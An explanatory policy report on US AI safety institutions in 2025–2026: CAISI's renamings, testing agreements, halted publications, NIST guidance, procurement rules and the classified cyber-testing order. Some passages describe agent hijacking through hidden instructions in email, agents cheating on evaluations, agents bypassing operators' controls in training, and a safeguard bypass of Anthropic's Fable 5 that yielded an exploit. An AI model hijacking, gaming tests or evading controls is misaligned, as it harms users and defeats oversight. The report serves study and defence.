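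A personnel memo almost closed the institute by accident. On the administration's first day, the Office of Personnel Management suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and much easier to dismiss than other federal staff. Nearly everyone at the institute was on probation, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a newsletter article from early 2025. The administration later clarified that it was not directing agencies to fire them.

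The article argued for keeping the institute and increasing its funding, because the government needs to know whether malicious people could use frontier models to cause a catastrophe. It also argued that Washington misunderstood the institute. Most of the staff worried about catastrophic risks, and the article's author knew of nothing the institute had published that deserved to be called "woke". But under Biden, "AI safety" had come to include everything from biased algorithms to human extinction, and many officials believed that the institute was involved in censoring AI or making it "woke".

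### The June 2025 renaming

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had worked through voluntary agreements and guidance, so it is unclear what limits he meant, at least in its case.

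The Commerce Department gave CAISI several tasks:

- It would help companies develop voluntary standards for securing AI systems, especially against cyberattacks and the misuse of biology and chemistry.
- It would make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security.
- It would assess American and foreign AI systems, follow how widely people were adopting adversaries' systems, and look for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system).
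- It would represent American interests abroad, in order to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and secure US dominance of international AI standards.

The first two tasks resemble what the institute was already doing. The last could conflict with its role as a tester. If CAISI found that an American model's safeguards were weak, a foreign regulator could cite the finding to justify the kind of rule CAISI is supposed to prevent. CAISI would then have a reason to keep the finding quiet, even if nobody told it to.

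Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research organisation, mainly objected to whom CAISI would serve. The old institute was meant to work with academics and civil society as well as companies, whereas Lutnick made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. But *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) also describes how little influence civil society had before. At a workshop in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked for civil society's concerns, such as bias and discrimination, to be part of every group's work. NIST did not adopt this suggestion, and the society group became a group on safety and security.

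Oduro wanted the institute to do more about bias, while the Hyperdimensional article treats bias as a distraction from the institute's real work. But both agree that the institute never did much about bias, so the renaming removed less of its work than the change of language suggests.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that NIST build AI incidents into existing incident response practices. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes a result from October 2026, ten voluntary practices that CAISI wrote with two security agencies. CAISI also used the plan as a basis for renegotiating its agreements with companies.

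### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with the institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and by then CAISI had renegotiated the first two. Google therefore had no announced agreement with the US institute when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and would not say whether a government had tested the model.

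NIST's May 5 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the best public account of the terms. CAISI can evaluate a company's models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do other research with the company. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, whereas CAISI's June 2025 tasks mentioned only unclassified evaluations.

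Classified testing lets evaluators with the right clearance judge whether a model's advice on the hardest steps in making a weapon would help anyone. A chemist at a civilian agency may not be allowed to know which steps those are, and so can't make that judgement. The disadvantage is that the public may never learn the result.

NIST described what the agreements allow but said little about what they require. It did not say whether a company has to submit every major model, how long before launch it must do so, or whether it can refuse to supply a version without safeguards. It also did not explain who decides what CAISI may publish. The only change it described from the renegotiation was that the older agreements were brought into line with Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan.

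These details could decide whether a test matters. If CAISI receives a model three weeks before launch and finds a serious flaw in the second week, the company has at most two weeks to fix it. The company can postpone the launch, but NIST's description includes no requirement to do so.

Meta and Amazon are missing from both NIST's announcement and the list of five companies whose models CAISI tests in Reuters' July 2026 article *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. Neither list claims to be complete, so either company could have an unannounced agreement, but there is no good public evidence that Meta has signed one. The government can test any model that Meta releases for download without asking, but by then it is too late to stop other people from downloading it.

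### More than 40 evaluations

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that companies had not yet released. If the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024, that is about two a month, which is a lot for a small office.

NIST did not list the 40 evaluations, and it gave the figure straight after a sentence that covers pre-release tests, assessments of released models and "other research". It is therefore unclear how many of the 40 were pre-deployment evaluations. It is also unclear how many different models were evaluated, because testers could count tests of one model's hacking and chemistry skills as two evaluations.

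CAISI has published only some of its results. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* names two published assessments, of GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both are Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

CAISI's testing agreements give it a reason to avoid publishing results that make American companies look bad. It learns about unreleased American models from the companies themselves, which could stop cooperating. It can download a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission, and it loses nothing if the developer dislikes the report. The 2025 mission gives some grounds for suspecting that CAISI also favours American companies deliberately, but the agreements would push it in that direction even if it had no such motive.

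NDTV also notes that CAISI has revealed little about how it evaluates models. This is a serious problem for any comparison between countries, as the international network's joint exercises showed. Comparisons of safeguards are especially easy to get wrong. An American company typically offers its best model through its own service, where separate filters can block dangerous conversations, while someone who downloads a model may run it without filters. A tester who compares the two is comparing a model and its filters with a model alone. That may be the right comparison for a government worried about what criminals can get hold of, but it is little help in judging which developer trained its model more carefully.

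### Did the tests lead to fixes?

NIST claims that the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements". The best evidence for this comes from 2025, when British and American testers attacked the classifiers that protected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards in response. The public summary does not separate the two teams' findings, so it is hard to know how much CAISI contributed.

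The evidence from 2026 is weaker. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. The two institutes share research and model testing under a memorandum of understanding, so they could have examined the same products.

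CAISI may have found flaws that the companies could not mention because the work was classified. It may have concentrated on measuring what the models could do, which doesn't produce a list of vulnerabilities. Or its much smaller team may have found less. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the companies write the system cards and CAISI no longer publishes its own assessments.

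In June the government got Anthropic to act on its safety concerns through export controls rather than a testing agreement. The Commerce Department imposed the controls on Mythos and Fable, and Lutnick lifted them nearly three weeks later, saying that the company had dealt with the concerns. CAISI appears to have tested a model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with the company. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that he was behind the discussions on restoring access. Transformer, however, considers CAISI peripheral and attributes the outcome to a contest between cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders.

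These accounts are compatible, since CAISI's director could have led the technical talks while other people made the decisions. Either way, a legal restriction on Anthropic's products gave the company a much stronger reason to respond than a tester's voluntary feedback would have.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House forced him out four days later. According to a Washington Post report cited by Financial Express, officials acted after realising he had worked for the company, with which the administration was feuding.

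Having worked at a frontier developer creates a conflict of interest for someone who will test that developer's models, but many of the people who know how to test such models have worked at one. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI and was still in his post in July, so the White House does not seem to have applied a general rule against former employees of AI companies.

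Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned on July 20. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official said everyone had understood the appointment to be interim. The department had not described it as interim in April, when it praised Fall's "scientific leadership", and NIST called him simply the director in May. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily and still held both posts in November.

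CAISI needed a permanent head, rather than an acting one, more than most government bodies do. This was because its influence depended on persuading companies and other officials to listen to it, and several other parts of the government were competing for its role that summer.

### The halt to public reports

The competition had become public in June. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The halt was to last while the government carried out Trump's executive order of the week before, which set up a separate scheme for classified testing. Officials also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements.

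Some officials believed Cairncross wanted more control over testing, and that the new order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thought model evaluations should give more weight to security. David Sacks, an outside investor who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the release of new models. CAISI thus had little support from either side, because it was too open for the officials who wanted secrecy and its testing was a potential obstacle for those who wanted speed.

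OpenAI, one of CAISI's defenders, discussed the importance of preserving CAISI's power with the administration and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. This may reflect respect for CAISI's staff, whom OpenAI's global affairs chief praised for their sophisticated testing. But a company would also have good reason to prefer a civilian tester that cannot delay a launch over security officials who might.

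The risk of helping attackers is a reasonable ground for keeping some results secret, but not for withholding every assessment. Companies can use a success rate, like those the UK institute published for Mythos Preview, to judge how urgently to improve their defences, and publishing it does not show criminals how to carry out an attack.

The halt continued after the reason originally given for it no longer applied. In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and in November the reports had still not resumed, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. CAISI continued to test models internally during the halt.

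Other decisions left CAISI out too. A June White House memo on national security named security officials in its section on AI threats but didn't mention CAISI. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The Commerce Department took part, but CAISI was not listed as a participant.

### "Super intelligence"

By October 2026 CAISI had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. The renaming came with no announced change of mission.

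A change in the centre's position inside the government may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the details are uncertain. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

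Closeness to political leaders could help an institute, but it could also make it easier for them to misrepresent or change its findings. The UK institute has gained from its closeness to the prime minister, whose AI adviser is also the institute's chief technology officer. It also publishes results under its own name, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if ministers make claims the tests do not support. The American centre had stopped publishing its assessments before it moved closer to the White House, so nobody outside would know if an official changed one.

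The centre still publishes work on how to test models, as opposed to results for particular ones, so the Associated Press's statement that it has stopped publishing its research is a little too broad. On November 24, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from a model.

The centre also helped develop DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI published in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as the first benchmark to come out of a joint research agreement from February 2025. The government chose the subject. Experts put together 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and carrying out syntheses, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful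 requests, which a well-trained model refuses. DualChem's questions are realistic, and their answers could serve a good purpose or a bad one, since the same process might produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. The models often classed questions as more or less sensitive than the experts did. They usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

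That last result is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that refused every question with a possible harmful use would be useless to chemists. It is more worrying that the models' willingness to answer did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much a novice could gain from a model, which is what Scale hoped to learn. The novice may have been able to find the same correct answer in a textbook, or may be unable to put it into practice. Measuring uplift properly requires comparing people who use the model with similar people who don't. The results also deserve an independent check because Scale sells testing, and its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" for the government. Scale has kept the questions private,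 which stops developers from training their models on them but makes such a check harder.

### What survived the changes of name

People commonly see this history either as the technical work carrying on under new management or as a body meant to protect the public becoming an arm of national security and industrial policy.

The first view is mostly right about the period up to May 2026. CAISI kept important staff, continued to test models before release and increased its announced agreements from two to five. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that testing and research had continued as they had under Biden. The emphasis on cyberattacks and weapons wasn't new either, since the institute's staff had cared most about catastrophic risks from the start.

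The second has more support in the centre's official purpose. The centre must now consider America's competitive position when it chooses what to study, and must resist foreign regulation. It has also largely stopped addressing harms such as discrimination. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argues that treating model safety as a matter of national security encourages secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

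The June 2026 order to stop publishing probably did more damage than the renaming a year earlier. After the renaming, CAISI could still tell the public what it had found about a model, whatever its officials said about innovation. After June it mainly gave technical advice to the rest of the government, and that month's events suggest the government did not always take it.

Companies are also hiring private evaluators, which makes the centre's purpose less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing plays if the largest developers use these firms or test their models themselves. One answer is that government testers can use classified knowledge and do not depend on developers' fees. But the centre's agreements are voluntary, so developers can limit what it sees or stop working with it, much as they can with a private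 evaluator.

### Ten million dollars and no statute

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over the same period, its testing agreements rose from none to five.

Transformer puts the US institute's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. By Transformer's figures, the UK institute has almost six times as much funding, while Associated Press reports eight times as much. The loan explains most of that difference. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff.

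Testing is also taking more time. Companies increasingly sell AI agents, and there is still no standard way to test how safely they act. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests would check only whether it had booked the right one, but a tester has to follow every step to find out whether the agent made a serious mistake along the way. That takes much longer when a task has thousands of steps.

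The administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", since the experts it needs can earn far more in private companies. The committee had unanimously approved a bill in June, H.R. 9363, that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources attribute the withdrawal to a procedural rule that limited how much the committee could authorise.

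A law would make the centre harder to abolish and could help it recruit people who want a stable job. But the bill, as Transformer describes it, would mostly let the centre continue its current work. Companies would still choose whether to submit their models, and no one would have to act on the results. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should have more authority and whether it should leave NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, partly because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

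A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. In July Transformer judged that the full draft had little chance in the current Congress, mainly because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws.

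## NIST's voluntary guidance and how it gains force

NIST was advising companies on AI risk before it had an institute to test their models. In 2020, Congress told it to produce guidance. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after three workshops and public comment on a concept paper and two drafts, according to NIST (2023). The framework is for any organisation that builds or uses AI, including frontier developers and hospitals. It is voluntary, but government buyers and legislatures can refer to it in rules that they enforce.

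### One risk, four functions

The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means setting up the people and policies for handling risk. "Map" means working out what could go wrong with a particular system, "measure" means testing for it, and "manage" means deciding what to do about the results. NIST splits these functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of which describe an outcome without specifying a method. Under MEASURE 2.7, for example, a system's security and resilience "are evaluated and documented".

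Suppose a state benefits office wants a chatbot, built on an outside company's model, to tell people whether they qualify for food aid. One risk is that it will tell eligible people they don't qualify, so they never apply.

Under govern, the office makes a senior official responsible for the decision to launch, adds the chatbot to its inventory of AI systems and prepares a fallback in case the outside model fails. Under map, staff write down who will use the chatbot and what information it lacks, and estimate how often it might make this mistake and how much harm would result. Local charities tell them that many users will write in Spanish. The office decides that it can tolerate the chatbot wrongly turning away 1% of eligible people.

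Under measure, staff who did not build the chatbot test it on 800 past cases in which the applicant was eligible, half in English and half in Spanish. The chatbot gets 3 of the English cases wrong (0.75%) and 14 of the Spanish ones (3.5%). NIST wants test results to include measures of uncertainty, and a careful tester would warn that 3 errors in 400 cases is not enough evidence to be confident that the true error rate is below 1%.

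Under the "manage" function, the office tests more English cases, gets a similar result and launches the chatbot in English only. Spanish speakers go to human staff for now. The office also lets users appeal and authorizes one employee to switch the chatbot off.

The office could instead have set its tolerance at 5%, launched in both languages and still followed the framework. NIST asks organisations to set and document their risk tolerance but leaves the level to them, much as the Seoul commitments let companies choose their own thresholds. Unlike the White House promises, the framework connects testing to release, because MANAGE 1.1 calls for a decision on whether development or deployment should go ahead.

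### Generative AI and misuse

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and uses through documents called profiles. It finalised one for generative AI on July 26, 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The profile covers 12 risks, including confidently stated falsehoods and easier access to information about weapons, and suggests just over 200 actions to address them. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page the agency updated and renamed in September 2026, also lists a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

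On the day it finalised the generative AI profile, NIST published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). Dual-use models are powerful general models that people could use for good or for serious harm, so this guidance is much closer in focus to the Seoul commitments than the general framework is. It recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect it from theft, measure the danger and deal with it before release.

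The US AI Safety Institute issued a second draft of AI 800-1, on managing misuse risk, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and NIST took comments until March 15. The draft has probably stalled since then. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, records nothing after the comment period closed. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not 800-1, though it was not a complete list.

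### The order to revise the framework

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, as IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reported. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised framework as future work. In August, more than a year after that instruction, NIST described a new version on its website as "in progress", and none seems to have appeared since.

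The clearest target is GOVERN 3, a category that prioritizes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". Other passages are less clear. MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training a model but doesn't mention climate change. MEASURE 2.11 covers fairness and bias, which an editor might treat as a reference to diversity and inclusion.

NIST could delete all three passages without changing the four functions, and an organisation could still choose to test for bias. But the benefits office in the example would have less prompting to compare its results in English and Spanish.

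### Agents and better tests

NIST's 2026 work deals more with testing and securing AI than with what a developer should do with a dangerous model. In February it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. At the time there were no consensus standards for agents, according to a keynote Schlenoff prepared for an American National Standards Institute summit. NIST also asked the public how to secure agents and received about 400 replies, and by March it was planning guidelines on this.

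One danger is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. An agent that sorts email might open a message telling it to forward the user's files to a stranger. To study this, CAISI built a replica of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and wrote a program that keeps refining its attacks. CAISI reported that security benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. An unsafe agent could therefore meet a standard that only required it to resist a fixed list of attacks.

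AI 800-2, a draft on automated evaluations, is meant to make test results more valid and easier for others to reproduce. AI 800-3 covers the statistics, which is useful because evaluators often run few trials, as the UK institute did with Mythos Preview. CAISI has also published research on agents that cheat on evaluations.

In July 2026 NIST launched a testbed that evaluates models on sequestered data, which developers can't see in advance, as ExecutiveGov reported.

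After a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, NIST also began revising its advice on responding to incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The second part would fill a gap, because an agent can do damage without anyone having broken into it.

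The ten practices that CAISI and two security agencies published in October deal with a narrower problem, agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing. They include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before letting it resume work.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Any AI system | Final, January 2023; revision in progress |
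| AI 600-1 | Generative AI profile | Final, July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of dual-use models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated evaluations | Draft, open for comment until March 31, 2026 |
| AI 800-3 and 800-4 | Statistics for evaluations; monitoring after release | Published by March 2026 |
| SP 800-239 | Security of AI data centres | Draft, open for comment until September 25, 2026 |
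| Incident practices | Agents that bypass controls in training or testing | Published October 2026 |

### What the government buys

Government contracts are probably the quickest way to make optional guidance binding. Federal purchasing rules already require contractors to implement SP 800-53, an older NIST catalogue of security and privacy controls. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) suggests that the draft on data centres could be written into contracts in the same way.

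The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, proposed a standard clause for AI contracts in March 2026. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a contractor would have had to provide certain documents if the government asked for them, including:

> System documentation consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines

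The same line also mentioned the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles" and transparency requirements, and gave system cards as an example of suitable documentation.

This would have been a light duty, because the clause covered only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures" and a company would not have had to write anything new. NIST also says the framework is not a checklist and lets organisations select the parts they want, so it is hard to see what documentation would be inconsistent with it. Unlike with a pledge, however, a contractor that failed to provide the documents would have been in breach of contract and could have lost business.

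Another part of the draft, which said an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the contractor's or AI provider's "discretionary policies", could have weakened companies' voluntary safeguards. A company's safety framework could easily count as a discretionary policy. A company might have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked an official's lawful request, but it could have kept refusals trained into the model, because the draft did not require retraining. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA removed this provision in June, after heavy criticism of the draft from industry.

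GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. It applies only when a large language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a version of the clause that requires contractors to pass some of their duties on to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring AI. The clause uses Appendix A of NIST's framework to define those activities. NIST wrote the appendix to explain who does what in an AI project, but it now helps determine which companies a federal contract reaches. The appendix also names experts in "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" among the people who help design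 AI, so NIST will probably have to edit it to comply with the Action Plan. If NIST also rewrites the descriptions of the activities, it could change which subcontractors the clause covers.

The final clause is much easier to enforce than a public promise. A contractor that learns it has materially violated the clause must tell the government within 72 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The government can run its own automated tests of the model and stop using it at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But GSA issued the clause as a departure from its normal regulations, so it can withdraw the clause unless it completes a formal rulemaking. The clause also doesn't apply to developers that don't sell to the government, directly or through a contractor, or to models that a company uses only internally.

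### State laws and courts

Some states reward companies for following NIST's guidance. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain intentional abuses, such as building a system to encourage people to harm themselves. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law contained a similar defence for companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework or an equivalent.

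These provisions give companies a reason to adopt the guidance without requiring it. They also give NIST some unintended influence over state law, because the Texas defence depends on the latest version of the profile. NIST could make the defence easier or harder to claim by editing the profile, which remains voluntary under federal law. The defence is probably more useful to a company that deploys chatbots for the public than to one worried about catastrophic misuse, which the Texas law mostly doesn't cover.

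Guidance can also matter in court even when no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may consider what other firms in the industry do. If most AI companies tested their systems along the lines NIST recommends, a company that did no testing would have more trouble defending itself.

However, common practice is only evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Tugs did not generally carry radios, but the appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same logic, an AI company could follow NIST's framework and still be held liable. It is hard to predict how much weight a court would give a framework that leaves so many decisions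 to the company.

### Use and effects

Organisations don't have to register to use the framework, so it is hard to know how many do. Surveys can't easily solve this, because a company that has adopted two of the 72 subcategories and one that has adopted them all could both truthfully say they use it. The number of users would also be a poor measure of safety.

When NIST published the framework, it postponed evaluating its effectiveness, including working out how to measure "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of AI systems. It listed nine benefits that users should expect, such as better documentation, clearer policies, a stronger culture of risk management and more capacity for testing. All nine concern how an organisation works or what it knows. None is a reduction in accidents or harm to the public, though NIST presumably hopes that would follow.

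There is little good public evidence on whether they do. A study like the one of ISO 14001 would be very hard to carry out, because NIST's framework has no official certification and AI has no equivalent of the government's records on factories. Contractors under the new GSA clause have to report security incidents that may affect government data. Those reports might eventually provide some evidence, but researchers could use them only if the government released them.

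## The 2026 US scheme for classified pre-release testing

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered a scheme in which security officials use classified tests to decide which AI models are so good at hacking that the government should examine them before release. Companies choose whether to take part. The scheme is much more secretive than NIST's guidance, which anyone can read and comment on in draft.

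The order followed months of reported debate inside the administration about models that could greatly speed up cyberattacks, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Pressure for a formal review process grew after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. Trump planned to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026).

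SiliconANGLE describes the final order as narrower than the May version. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls it nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. Both could be right if the leaked draft already included concessions to the executives. According to Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk*, the postponed version proposed a voluntary review of 90 days. The final order allows up to 30 days, so if that report is right, the change could save a company two months on each major release.

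### From classified test to limited release

The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days to design the scheme, which has four steps:

1. The government develops classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
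2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the company's secrets and restrict how officials use the model.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The last step is meant to give defenders a head start. For example, if a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs water pumps, a few utilities that can use it a month before everyone else can fix some of those flaws before criminals have the same tool. In the order, Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools, including covered models where appropriate.

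Section 3 of the order ends with a clause that rules out using the section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also doesn't specify what should happen if the tests reveal a serious danger. If officials found that a model could hack into power stations, nothing in the scheme would stop the company from releasing it the next day.

The threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also very good at cyberattacks.

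### Thirty days before which release?

Under the order, the government's access period of up to 30 days comes before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Press reports often place it before a model's general release instead. For instance, the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the government gets access up to 30 days before companies release models "more broadly".

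The government therefore gets access before the limited release. If a company plans to release a model to 40 selected organisations on October 1 and to the public on December 1, the government's access could start on September 1. Under the common misreading, all 40 organisations could have the model for a month before any official saw it. The word "other" also suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner.

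The order sets a maximum of 30 days, so a company that offered three would still be within its terms. The order does not cover the case where a developer releases directly to the public without going to trusted partners first, though the 30 days would presumably come before the public release.

### The agencies in charge

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, part of the Defense Department) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the design of the scheme. They must consult several others, including the director of NIST. The NSA's director then makes the key determination after consulting a shorter list of officials that does not include NIST's director.

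The order doesn't mention CAISI, the testing centre within NIST. CAISI can advise on the scheme's design through its parent agency, but it has no formal say over which models the scheme covers. It keeps its own agreements with companies, which cover more than hacking.

The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging models' hacking skills because it knows far more about real attacks than a civilian standards body does. But it may also want to use the models itself, since one that is dangerous in criminals' hands could be useful to an intelligence agency. That makes the restrictions on how officials may use a model important, and the order leaves the agencies and companies to decide what those restrictions are. The law firm Ropes & Gray says foreign developers may hesitate to submit their models to an American signals intelligence agency, and their own governments may object.

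According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the scheme also lacks outside validation because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money, but their independence from the NSA is less clear because they work under Defense Department contracts.

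### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

The agencies were still designing the scheme when the government intervened against a model already on the market. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners could use it, for defensive security work.

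Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive did not order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

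The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest explanation. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere.

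But Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and its comparison covers only the flaws described in Amazon's report. Officials could reasonably have worried that the same technique would work on harder targets, where Fable's greater ability would matter. Anthropic says the technique did not unlock the hacking skills unique to Mythos, but outsiders would need Amazon's report and the government's evidence to check this.

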